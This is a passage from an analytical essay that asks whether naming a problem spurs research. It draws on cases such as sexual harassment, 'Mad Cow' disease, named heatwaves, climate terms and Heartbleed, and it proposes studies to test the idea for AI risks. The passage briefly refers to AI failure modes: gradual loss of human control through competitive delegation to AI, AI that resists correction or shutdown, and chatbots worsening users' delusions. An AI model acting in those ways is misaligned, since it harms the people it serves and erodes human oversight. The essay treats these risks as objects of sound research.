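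Critics reply that women understood what was happening to them, and could discuss it with one another, before the term existed. Rebecca Mason argued in 2011 that Fricker had not properly distinguished what women understood from what powerful people understood. The people who lacked the idea were mainly employers and officials. A better word also does little when the listener doesn't want to understand. Gaile Pohlhaus argued in 2012 that powerful people sometimes refuse to learn concepts that others have already worked out, which she called "willful hermeneutical ignorance".

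The history partly supports the critics. The women in Ithaca decided to hold their meeting before they had the term "sexual harassment", and other women had already gone to court. One was Paulette Barnes, who said she lost her job at the Environmental Protection Agency because she refused to have sex with her boss. The phrase may be slightly older than the usual story suggests, since Mary Rowe, an administrator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used it in a report in the early 1970s. The phrase did not spread widely until campaigners put it on posters.

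Barnes's case comes close to testing whether the name mattered. A federal judge dismissed it in 1974 as a dispute about a personal relationship. In 1977 an appeals court decided that what she described was sex discrimination. Between the two decisions, her allegations stayed the same and the term "sexual harassment" spread. But a higher court made the second decision, another federal judge had accepted a similar claim in 1976, and the women's movement had been pressuring employers and newspapers throughout. Any of these could have changed the result.

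Both Fricker and her critics can accept that Wood's claim failed because the official who handled it had no category for what had happened to her. Wood herself knew what had happened and could make other women understand it. In 1980 the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law issued guidelines on sexual harassment, and after that a woman in Wood's position could write "sexual harassment" on the form. An applicant whose research fits none of a funder's headings has a milder version of the same problem.

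### "Mad Cow" and French beef

The effect of either name is hard to separate from that of the campaign behind it. *Emotional and Deliberative Reactions to a Public Crisis* (Sinaceur, Heath and Cole, 2005) examines a danger that had several names in use at once. French newspapers sometimes wrote about "Mad Cow" disease and sometimes used its scientific names. People ate less beef in the months after many articles had used "Mad Cow", but articles with the scientific names did not affect how much they ate. A government bureaucracy showed the reverse pattern, taking more action on the disease after coverage that used the scientific names.

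However, journalists may have chosen their words to suit the news. They may have written "Mad Cow" in frightening stories, such as when infected beef turned up in French supermarkets in the autumn of 2000, and used the scientific name when an expert committee published its findings. If so, shoppers would have reacted to the frightening events, and officials to the committee, whatever the newspapers called the disease.

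A laboratory study by the same researchers avoids this problem because they decided which name people saw. People chose purely based on how they felt when they saw "Mad Cow", but considered how likely they thought the harm was when they saw the scientific names. Setbon, Raude and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Perception of the “Mad Cow Disease” in France*, report a similar pattern from two surveys of French adults. Worry was a better predictor of avoiding beef than people's own estimates of the risk, and people who especially liked beef avoided it less.

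This is the best evidence here that a name can change what people do. Sinaceur and colleagues concluded that the label "Mad Cow" made people behave less rationally, but it was two to four times as common as the scientific labels. If their result applies more widely, the name that gets the most public attention may be the wrong one to use with a ministry.

### Heatwaves called Zoe, Lucifer and Anton

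Weather agencies have named hurricanes for decades so that people can follow the warnings. In 2022 the Spanish city of Seville began naming its most dangerous heatwaves too, starting with Zoe that July. Researchers surveyed 2,022 adults in Seville and other parts of Spain a couple of months later. Scientific American's *Should Heat Waves Be Named like Hurricanes?* reports that only about 6% could recall the name without help. Those who could said they had taken slightly more precautions than those who couldn't, on average about a quarter of one precaution more from a list of five, such as staying indoors.

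The name may not have caused even that difference. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 follow news about the heat closely and take three of the five precautions on average, while everyone else takes 2.5. If 40 of the close followers and 20 of the others remember the name, those who remember it will average 2.83 precautions and the rest 2.53. That gap of 0.3 is slightly larger than the one in Spain, even though the name had no effect in this example. The researchers had hoped to compare the area around Seville with regions outside the campaign, but people in those regions had heard of Zoe nearly as often.

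Experiments can deal with this problem. In *How concerning is Lucifer?*, Summers, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked 2,152 people in England and 1,981 in Italy to imagine a warning about a heatwave next summer. Each participant read one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the heatwave had no name, was called Lucifer or was called Arnold. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how severe they expected the heatwave to be, how concerned they would be and how much they would trust the warning. They also said how likely they were to take various precautions.

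The names made no difference to the precautions people intended to take in either country. In England, people were about five points more concerned about Lucifer than about the unnamed heatwave. In Italy, where the media have called hot spells after mythological figures for over a decade, Lucifer had no effect, but people were about two points less concerned about Arnold. Perhaps they assumed a heatwave with such a mild name couldn't be very bad. The names explained less than 1% of the variation in concern in each country. When Summers and colleagues added people's views on climate change, their experience of recent hot weather, and their age and sex, they could explain 26% in England and 35% in Italy.

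A smaller German experiment suggests that naming a heatwave can make people take it less seriously. Sprengholz, Bruckmann and Wolstein (2025), in *Effects of naming heatwaves on risk perception and protective behaviour*, showed 272 people over 60 an invented newspaper report about a heatwave that was either called Anton or Antonio or left unnamed. Sprengholz and colleagues had predicted that a name would make people take the danger more seriously. Instead, people who read about a named heatwave rated the risk to their health about half a point lower on a seven-point scale and were less inclined to cool their homes beforehand. Both groups were about equally willing to stay somewhere cool during the heatwave.

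The name may have made the heatwave sound routine, because Europeans have long named ordinary high- and low-pressure systems. People may also think that experts are watching a named event closely, or that naming hot weather is an exaggeration. But the participants had volunteered for a panel that repeatedly answered questions about heat, so a report's wording may have affected them differently from other people.

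Research on storms is no more encouraging. According to the review by Summers and colleagues, an American experiment found that naming a winter storm made no clear difference to how dangerous people thought it was. In another, people thought an unnamed tropical storm was slightly more severe than a named one. However, British traffic data showed that drivers were more cautious during Storm Doris in 2017 than during a similar unnamed storm in 2014, though much else could have differed between the two days.

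According to the same review, researchers reported in 2014 that hurricanes with female names did more damage, and suggested that people took them less seriously. But every hurricane had a female name for about two decades up to 1979, and buildings and warnings have improved since then. When other researchers accounted for this, the effect disappeared. The same mistake would be easy to make when comparing older names for AI risks with newer ones, because any difference would also reflect whatever else changed over time.

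Most projects that name or rank heatwaves have ended after a summer or two. Scientific American quotes Kristie Ebi, an expert on heat and health, who sees no evidence that names make people more aware or more careful. A ranking system in Greece has lasted longer and spread to six cities. When a heatwave reaches the top category, the Greek Red Cross sends teams to check on vulnerable people and hand out water, so the system does not depend only on how the public reacts to a label.

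Heatwaves are also awkward to name. Andrea Taylor, who worked on the English and Italian experiments, points out in the University of Leeds' *Should the UK name heatwaves like storms?* that a storm is usually over in a day, whereas a long hot spell might be one heatwave or several. The beginning of competitive delegation is even less clear. Nobody could say on which day the food wholesalers lost control, so people who want to name the problem can't attach the name to an event.

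### New words for climate change

In 2019 the *Guardian* decided to prefer "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" to "climate change", which it thought sounded too passive and gentle. The change does not seem to help. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to one of five terms. According to Grist, about 70% were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", 65% about the "crisis" or "emergency", and 48% about "climate justice". The dramatic terms did not make the problem seem more urgent, and the choice of term had less effect on people's willingness to support climate policies or eat less red meat.

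Bruine de Bruin and colleagues think familiarity explains much of this. Planetizen reports that almost 90% of participants knew the two older terms but only 33% knew "climate justice". People who did not recognise a term were generally less concerned and less willing to act. Any newly coined name runs this risk, since it starts out unfamiliar. "Climate justice" may also have done badly because it draws attention to who causes the harm and who suffers from it, so participants may have been reacting to a different subject. *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling on reactions*, a study of the Taiwanese public, separates the two possibilities by distinguishing the effects of terminology from those of framing.

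In *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, Goldwert, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of terms, from "greenhouse gases" to "global boiling". They recruited people from 63 countries for their first experiment and 1,601 American adults for their second. In *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action*, Young (2025) reports that about three quarters of participants in the international experiment said they were willing to act, whichever term they saw. Politics, age and education made no difference.

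Earlier research had suggested that wording mattered more. In one American experiment with 2,267 people, belief that the problem existed was about 6 percentage points higher when the question mentioned "climate change" than when it mentioned "global warming". Among Republicans, the gap was about 16 points. The Psychologist describes a later attempt to repeat this with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which 88.8% agreed that the climate was changing and 88.0% that it was warming, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first result may have been a fluke, or people may have since made up their minds, so that the wording no longer affected their answers.

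### Software flaws with logos

Security researchers give thousands of software flaws a catalogue number each year, and a few flaws also get a name and a logo. The best known is Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014. It was a mistake in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. It let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Its catalogue number was CVE-2014-0160, but one of the companies that discovered it gave it the catchier name, a website and a picture of a bleeding heart. The evening news soon covered it.

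In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24% to 55% of popular secure websites had been vulnerable. The largest sites fixed the flaw very quickly. Sites also needed to replace their digital certificates, because an attacker might already have copied the keys, but this step was less obvious and only about 10% of vulnerable sites took it within a month.

The researchers also ran an experiment on servers that were still vulnerable to Heartbleed weeks after the news broke. They emailed a randomly chosen group of operators first and left the rest for later. In the first group 39.5% fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% in the second. The operators had already had plenty of time to hear of Heartbleed, but a message about their own machines raised the repair rate by nearly half.

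Simply comparing named flaws with numbered ones would not show how much names help, because the people who find a flaw usually name it when they think it is serious, and serious flaws would get more attention anyway. Sometimes they misjudge how serious a flaw is. In March 2016, the people who found a flaw called Badlock announced its name and logo three weeks before they released any details. When the details came out, many security experts thought the flaw was much less serious than the publicity had implied, and complained about the hype.

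Heartbleed did lead to more money for a neglected problem. Before it, the foundation behind OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, and only one person worked on the software full time. Within weeks, large technology companies had pledged more than $3 million to support OpenSSL and similar projects. The money was meant to address the world's dependence on software that a few overworked people maintained. Programmers had known about this problem for years, and it had no catchy name. "Heartbleed" was the name of one bug that resulted from it, and that bug was serious enough to get attention under a duller name.

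### Naming and renaming

These cases differ in what people knew before they heard the name. Naming, in the strict sense, means labelling something that people have not yet recognised as a single problem, while renaming means giving a new label to a problem they already recognise. The naming hypothesis is mainly about naming in the strict sense, but nearly all the experiments test renaming or something close to it.

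| Case | What people already had | What the new name came with | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battered-child syndrome | Several names that few doctors responded to | A hospital survey, advice on diagnosis and lobbying | Reporting laws in every state within five years |
| Sexual harassment | Shared experiences and some lawsuits | A public campaign | Court victories and federal guidelines |
| "Mad Cow" | Scientific names for the same disease | Alarming news | Less beef eaten |
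| Named heatwaves | The word "heatwave" and a warning | Nothing else, in the experiments | Little or no change in intended precautions; less home cooling in Germany |
| Climate terms | "Climate change" | Nothing else, in the experiments | No greater willingness to act |
| Heartbleed | A catalogue number | A logo, a website and a very serious flaw | Fast but incomplete repairs, and new funding |

The names in the experiments came with no extra information, which makes the results easier to interpret but also explains why the effects are so small. People who read a warning about a heatwave called Lucifer learn nothing more than they would if the heatwave had no name. By contrast, a woman who heard the term "sexual harassment" in 1975 could learn that other women had been through the same thing and that some of them were organising.

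Naming in the strict sense is hard to test in an experiment, because a researcher who wants to know how people respond to an unnamed problem has to describe it to them, and by then they know about it. Summers and colleagues mention this limit in their own work. Everyone in their experiments received a warning, so the results can't show whether naming a heatwave makes people more likely to hear that it is coming. If names work mainly by helping news spread, these experiments would have missed most of their effect.

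Kempe had been using the phrase "child abuse" for years before his 1962 paper, so "battered-child syndrome" was closer to a renaming than its reputation suggests. But most doctors did not yet see the broken bones on their X-rays as part of one problem, and for them the paper was closer to a first naming. Slow loss of human control was in a similar position in January 2025. For readers of Critch or Christiano, "gradual disempowerment" was a new term for a familiar worry, while an economist who had read neither learned of the worry and the term together. If the name had any effect, it should have been larger on the economist.

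In October 2026 the news agency Reuters introduced the term "heat storm" for the largest heatwaves. Reuters' *How (and why) we developed 'The Age of Heat Storms'* explains that scientists had no universally accepted definition of a heatwave, so its journalists consulted two dozen researchers and built one. They defined a heat storm as a heatwave that covers at least 1% of the planet at its peak, an area about half the size of Canada. The New Republic's *When the Term “Heat Wave” Is No Longer Enough*, which welcomed the term, reports that under this definition there were about five heat storms a year in the 1960s and there are now about 102.

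This is much closer to naming than a switch from "climate change" to "climate crisis", because nobody had grouped these events this way before. But the definition mattered more than the name, since the journalists could have counted heatwaves of that size without calling them anything. They say their analysis persuaded them that they needed a term. Some scientists disliked the word they chose because "storm" already has a precise meaning in meteorology, but the definition is public, so those scientists can use it without the name.

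### From the public to researchers

People in the heatwave experiments were deciding whether to close the curtains or drink more water. A researcher who takes up a new problem may be committing several years to it, and also has to persuade a supervisor or a funder. If names didn't get people to cool their homes, they seem unlikely to change the course of a researcher's career. But researchers spend much of their time searching for papers and filling in applications, and names have practical uses there that they don't have in a heatwave.

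A public health campaign also has to change the behaviour of a large part of the population, whereas a research field can double with a few dozen recruits. Suppose that 5,000 researchers read about a risk, and that 1% would start working on it if it were only described, and 2% if it had a good name. The name would then bring in 50 extra people, enough to double a field of 50. In an experiment with 1,000 people in each group, we should expect about 10 recruits without the name and 20 with it, and chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of that size. So the weak average effects in these experiments do not rule out an effect large enough to matter to a small field.

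Unfamiliar terms may deter researchers less than they deter the public. Someone looking for a thesis topic could even take an unfamiliar term as a sign that something is left to discover. Funders may be more cautious. If they behave like the French officials in the study of "Mad Cow", they will respond better to a technical term than to an alarming one, although that finding comes from one bureaucracy and one disease.

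Doctors in the 1950s are probably the closest match to AI researchers, because they were specialists who decided for themselves which problems to study. A growing number were already writing about inflicted injuries before Kempe named battered-child syndrome in 1962, and the radiologists who led this work had professional reasons to do it. The main change after 1962 was in what legislators did. Similarly, women had begun to organise and sue over sexual harassment without the term, but officials had no category for their complaints. In both cases, the name seems to have helped more in getting institutions to act than in getting the first people to work on the problem.

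Institutions also tend to take the cheap steps first. American states took only five years to pass laws requiring doctors to report abuse, but much longer to pay for enough staff to handle the reports. Adding gradual disempowerment to a funder's or government's list of risks is like passing a reporting law. Paying people to study it is more like paying for the services De Francis was still waiting for in 1967.

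## Studies that could test the claim

A fair test of the naming hypothesis would compare AI failures that are alike except that some have names. A failure here means one specific way AI could cause harm, such as the wholesalers' trap. Four kinds of study could do this, two using existing texts and two using experiments. Nobody appears to have published any of the four for AI risks, though researchers in other fields have tried parts of them.

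### Old texts read without hindsight

Most of what we know about early accounts of slow loss of control comes from people who looked for them after the problem became better known. A less biased study would start with old texts and list every failure they describe, including the ones people have since forgotten.

1. The researchers choose texts by a fixed rule, such as every AI safety post on one forum and every paper at three conferences from 2016 to 2019.
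2. Two coders read each text separately and copy out every passage that explains how AI could cause harm. They then merge passages that describe the same failure.
3. The coders record whether anyone had named the failure by the end of 2019, and summarise it without using the name.
4. Other coders, who see only the summaries, rate each failure's importance and tractability.
5. A separate team, which doesn't know the ratings, counts the people and papers that dealt with each failure from 2020 to 2024.

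The researchers then compare named and unnamed failures with similar ratings. In this invented example, the coders find 200 failures, and the table shows how many led to later work.

| Rating | Named | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Low | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 32 of 80 (40%) | 28 of 120 (23%) |

Named failures led to work more often overall, but only because more of them had high ratings. A result like this would count against the causal version of the hypothesis. If named failures led to work more often within each rating, that would support the causal version, but reverse causation could produce the same gap. The study's main weakness is that someone might name a failure because a funder has already shown interest, and no coder could learn that from a summary.

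Hindsight is also hard to avoid. A coder in 2026 knows that chatbots have worsened some people's delusions, and will probably take a 2023 warning about this more seriously than most psychiatrists did then. Language models have the same problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that a modern model's apparent foresight about the past may be "memorized hindsight", and presents a model trained only on text from before a 1913 cutoff.

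The models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) are closer to what this study needs. They are small chat models with a different training cutoff for each year from 1999 to 2024, so the 2019 model could rate failures from 2019. But they are weak. An automatic judge preferred their answers to those of another small chat model only 13% to 17% of the time. When asked to complete a list of American presidents, the 2016 model listed George W. Bush as president after the 2008 election, so it is unlikely to judge well whether a research problem is tractable.

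It would be simpler to use ratings made before the later work happened. The specialists in *Expert Survey* rated 105 research areas between December 2024 and March 2025. MIT's survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026), collected ratings of 24 risks from 272 experts in late 2025. By 2030, researchers could check which of these areas and risks had attracted work. But everything on both lists has a heading, so somebody would need to collect similar ratings for unnamed failures soon. They would also need more raters, since only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area in *Expert Survey*.

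Medical research shows why a study needs to include the unnamed failures. *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics* (2021) examines 1,279 terms added to a standard index of medical subjects. Terms that appeared in at least one clinical trial had a median popularity of 272, compared with 45 for the rest. Names can therefore differ greatly in popularity for reasons that have little to do with wording. But every topic in the data had a name, so the study can't show what happens to topics without one. Cheng and colleagues' study of scientific terms had the same problem.

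### Following a problem by its meaning

A count of papers that contain "gradual disempowerment" would rise even if researchers only applied the new name to work they were already doing. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) describes this kind of renaming in text generation with language models, where old methods came back under newer names such as "self-consistency". It suggests that renaming is one reason researchers stop citing older papers, and notes that few people have studied it.

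To separate growth in research from relabelling, researchers would have to count every paper about the problem, whatever term it used. They would first define the problem without using any of its names. For slow loss of control, a text might qualify if it argues that people could permanently lose influence because institutions that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't. They would then collect papers and posts from several years before and after the name appeared, including some from economics and political science.

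The researchers would then blank out all the known names, so that coders had to judge the content. He et al. mention a similar precaution in finance, where researchers hide companies' identities from language models. A model could pick out likely matches for people to check. The checkers should also read a random sample of the texts it rejected, to estimate how many matches it missed.

These invented figures show how much the method could matter for a name coined in January 2025.

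| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that use the name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Papers about the problem | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The keyword count rises by 60 between 2024 and 2026, but the number of papers about the problem rises by only 30, from 40 to 70. That number was already growing by 10 a year, so we would have expected 60 papers in 2026 without the name. The name might explain the other 10, but so might the long paper that introduced it and progress in AI. If similar topics without a new name also grew faster after 2024, the name may not explain any of the increase.

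The naming hypothesis would be doubtful if research on a problem repeatedly started growing before the problem was named and didn't speed up afterwards compared with neighbouring topics. The study would need dozens of problems, because the effect of a name can't be separated from the effect of whatever arrived with it in a single case. Even dozens might not be enough if most names arrive in papers that also contain new arguments or results, which is this design's main weakness. The most useful cases would be names that spread without any new argument, but these are rare. "Goal misgeneralization" comes fairly close, because the first experiments preceded the name by about a year, but the paper that coined it also added a definition and new examples.

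Researchers would also have to find out when each name was introduced. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) gives about 1.67 million terms a score called ForeCite, which helps to find the paper that introduced a term. The score is high when nearly all later papers that contain the term cite the same earlier paper. This method would not work well for "AI psychosis", which spread through the news. Researchers would also need the original version of every paper, because authors sometimes add a new term to an old paper, as Langosco and colleagues did. Even the right publication date may be too late if the authors had been using the name in talks and drafts for months.

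Existing software for studying old texts solves only part of the problem. In *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, Zichert and Simons (2026) explain that historians distinguish a concept from the words people use for it, but most computer methods start with a word. For example, Zichert and other researchers traced the idea of a virtual particle by following the word "virtual" through physics papers from 1924 to 2022. This shows how the word's meaning changed, but it would miss anyone who described the idea without the word.

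*Beyond frequency measures* (Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn, 2026) compares what terms meant in two periods. It uses terms that had become much more common, which makes sense for spotting trends in technology but leaves out names that never caught on.

Zichert and Simons also warn that language models may read modern meanings into older texts. A model trained on many discussions of gradual disempowerment might find the idea in a 2012 paper about ordinary factory automation. That would inflate the early count and make the name look less important than it was, so people should check the oldest matches especially carefully.

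Co-citation, a method Zichert and Simons trace to work by Small in 1973, counts how often later authors cite the same two papers together, so it doesn't depend on the words they use. If many authors cited both Christiano's and Critch's posts before 2025, they probably already saw the posts as dealing with related problems. This would be useful evidence about people who knew the posts, but it would miss an economist who had the same worry and had read neither.

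### The same failure with and without a label

An experiment could randomly assign who sees a name. AI researchers or grant reviewers would read ten short project proposals and choose one to receive real money. One proposal would deal with an obscure failure. Half the participants would see a name for that failure in the proposal's title and text, and the other half would see a plain phrase such as "this problem". The other nine proposals would be the same for everyone.

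If people chose at random, about 10% would pick the proposal on the obscure failure. Suppose the label raises this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 682

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The experiment needs about 685 people per group, or 1,370 in all. Another common version of the formula gives 686 per group.

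It would be hard to find that many specialists. *Expert Survey* invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. At that rate, the experiment would need more than 13,000 invitations, but 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. The organisers could instead recruit graduate students in machine learning, or ask each person to judge several failures. If each judged eight, about 170 people would provide the same number of judgements.

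Using several failures would also make the result depend less on one unusually good or bad label. But if the same person chose between labelled and unlabelled failures, choosing one would mean rejecting the other, so the gap could look large even if labels attracted no extra money overall. It would be better to show each person only labelled failures or only unlabelled ones, and to include some ordinary projects as alternatives.

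If both groups chose the obscure failure 10% of the time, that would be limited evidence against the idea that labels influence funding decisions. With 685 people per group, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 3 percentage points, so the result could rule out a rise from 10% to 15% but not a rise to 12%. An even smaller effect could matter to a small field. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of researchers who take up a problem would require about 2,300 people per group.

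Medical researchers have run experiments much like this one. In *A randomised on-line survey exploring how health condition labels affect behavioural intentions*, Thomas, Spence and colleagues (2020) asked 256 adults to imagine test results that were only just abnormal. Some read that they might have "pre-diabetes", for example, while others read that their blood sugar was slightly raised. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to have follow-up tests. Those who saw labels scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thomas and colleagues had designed the study to detect a difference of one point, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

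Earlier experiments found that labels made people want more tests or treatment, but most involved illnesses with symptoms, and some used the word "cancer". In *Cancer Labeling, Risk Perception, and Treatment Choices*, 802 British and American participants read about a blood condition called either a cancer or a blood disorder. People in both countries thought the cancer sounded more serious, but the label clearly changed treatment choices only in Britain. An experiment on AI risks should measure what people choose, because a label can make a problem seem worse without changing what they do about it.

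The main weakness of this experiment is that, like the heatwave experiments, it can't show whether names help people hear about a problem. To test part of this, the organisers could ask participants a week later to spend half an hour looking for earlier work on the failure, then compare how much each group found.

### Naming a random half

The most direct test would be to name some failures and leave similar ones unnamed. The closest published example is Thompson and Hanley's experiment in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017). They asked doctoral students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not cover, then posted a randomly chosen half. They compared journal papers from before and after the posting, and estimated that posting an article changed about 1 in 300 of the meaningful words in related papers. They measured wording because scientists rarely cite Wikipedia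 even when they use it.

Thompson and Hanley's result shows that a randomized trial can detect changes in what scientists write, and much of their method would suit a trial of names. The result does not show that names matter, because the trial tested whole articles.

1. The organisers find 60 failures that someone has described but nobody has named. They arrange them in 30 pairs with similar importance, tractability and subject matter.
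2. They invent a label for all 60 and write an article of the same length about each one.
3. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide which article will use its label. The other gets a plain descriptive title, and its label stays secret.
4. They publish all 60 articles in the same place on the same day.
5. Two years later, people who don't know which failures got labels count the researchers, papers and grants devoted to each. They search by meaning, as in the before-and-after study.

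The organisers should publish all 60 articles, because describing only the named failures would test whether publicity helps rather than whether naming does. They should also keep an unnamed failure in its original group even if someone else names it during the trial. Thompson and Hanley followed a similar rule when Wikipedia's editors rewrote or rejected some of their articles. At the end, the organisers could release the remaining labels, as Thompson and Hanley eventually posted the articles they had held back.

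If the named half attracted no more work than the other half, that would be strong evidence against names having a large effect. With 30 failures in each group, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 40% in the share that anyone works on. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, it would need about 1,370 failures in total. The trial could therefore challenge the strong version of the hypothesis, which requires a large effect, but it could easily miss a modest one.

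This limited power is the main weakness, and a lack of readers would make it worse. Thompson and Hanley's chemistry articles averaged more than 4,400 views a month, but the 45 econometrics articles in their second trial received less than a thirtieth as many, too few for a useful test. Articles about 60 obscure AI failures might attract no more readers. Two years is also a short time for researchers to read about a problem, find funding and finish a paper. The organisers could look for earlier signs, such as grant applications, and repeat the count after five years.

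Researchers might also move from the unnamed failures to the named ones. Suppose 20 people would have worked on each group of failures, and the labels cause five to switch. The trial would then show a large effect, with 25 people on the named failures and 15 on the others, even though the total number of researchers was still 40. To check for this, the organisers could ask new researchers what they had planned to work on before they read the articles.

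### Data that already exist

The best starting list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects entries from published lists of risks. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reports about 770 entries in August 2024 and more than 1,700 by December 2025. The second version came out in December 2024, a month before the name "gradual disempowerment" appeared, so it records how people classified AI risks just before then.

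Some of the 1,700 entries overlap, however. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that the repository lists equivalent ideas from different sources separately, so coders would have to merge them before counting. They should not avoid this work by relying on a single source, because MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reports that even the most thorough one left out about 30% of the risks in the full collection.

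*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, is a useful starting point for measuring the amount of technical research. Its authors went through a year of alignment papers and forum posts and arranged about 800 links by research agenda. The *Shallow Review* website also lists how many agendas address each of several alignment problems, including 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for the difficulty of building AI that accepts correction or shutdown. However, an agenda may involve one person or fifty, and the authors spent only about two hours on each entry.

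Government attention is easier to compare across risks. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project in which the MIT AI Risk Repository and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, matched more than 1,000 governance documents to categories of AI risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, has also collected expert ratings of how serious the risks are. Researchers could already compare these ratings with the number of documents that mention each risk. The experts put "competitive dynamics" among the five risks with the most severe expected harms. If few documents dealt with it, that would suggest neglect by governments, but not that a missing name was the cause, since the category already has one.

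Reports of real incidents could reveal problems that researchers never wrote about. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes AIAAIC, a collection of more than 2,200 incidents covered by the media. Forum tags could help researchers find early discussions of a problem, because LessWrong readers can add a new tag to an old post. But unnamed problems rarely have tags, so coders would still have to read posts that lack a relevant tag.

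### How many failures nobody has listed

All these studies would miss failures that are not in their sources. Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and one solution is capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked. The same method works with lists. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes how software engineers use it to estimate the number of undiscovered defects from the defects that two independent reviewers find.

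Suppose two teams search separately for AI failures. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all failures, there must be 100:

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), so the estimate implies that both missed 42.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out the conditions for using this formula. The two lists must be independent, all cases must be equally easy to find, matches between the lists must be correct, and the population must not change. AI failures probably violate all four conditions.

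The formula can underestimate the total when some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 272 failures, 72 well known in AI safety and 200 obscure. The first team finds half of the well-known ones and 4 obscure ones, 40 in all. The second finds a third of the well-known ones and 6 obscure ones, 30 in all. We would expect them to share about 12 well-known failures and probably no obscure ones, so the formula would give a total of 100 instead of 272.

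The teams are also unlikely to be independent, because they will read many of the same papers and forums. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* explains that the estimate will be too low if being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other. The estimate could instead be too high if the second team looked only for what the first had missed. If this reduced the overlap to 4, the estimate would rise to 300. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* considers a similar problem, in which people who took part in one survey avoid the next.

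Matching the lists would be especially difficult. It is much less clear whether Alexander's "ascended economy" and Critch's "production web" are the same failure than whether two reports of a death concern the same person. If the teams matched entries more generously and found 18 in common, the estimate would fall to about 67. If they were stricter and found 6, it would rise to 200. New kinds of AI also create new failures, so the total could change while the teams were searching.

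The 100 is best read as a rough minimum, and even that holds only if the failures are matched carefully and the teams search separately. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, researchers expected doctors to miss more of the milder cases of whooping cough, and chose a method that estimates a lower bound. No version of capture-recapture can count failures that neither team could have found, such as those that depend on an idea nobody has had yet.

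A less ambitious method would estimate how likely the next description is to contain a new type of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method to help developers decide when to stop testing. The original method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If coders had read 500 descriptions of AI failures, and 40 types of failure had appeared only once, the chance of finding a new type in the next description would be about 40 ÷ 500, or 8%.

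Li and colleagues' version lets testers check the result as often as they like and stop when the probability is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. Coders working through old texts could use it to decide when to stop reading. But the basic method assumes the next description comes from the same kind of source as the earlier ones. After 500 forum posts by AI safety researchers, the 8% would apply to another such post, but not to a report by a nurse or a food wholesaler.
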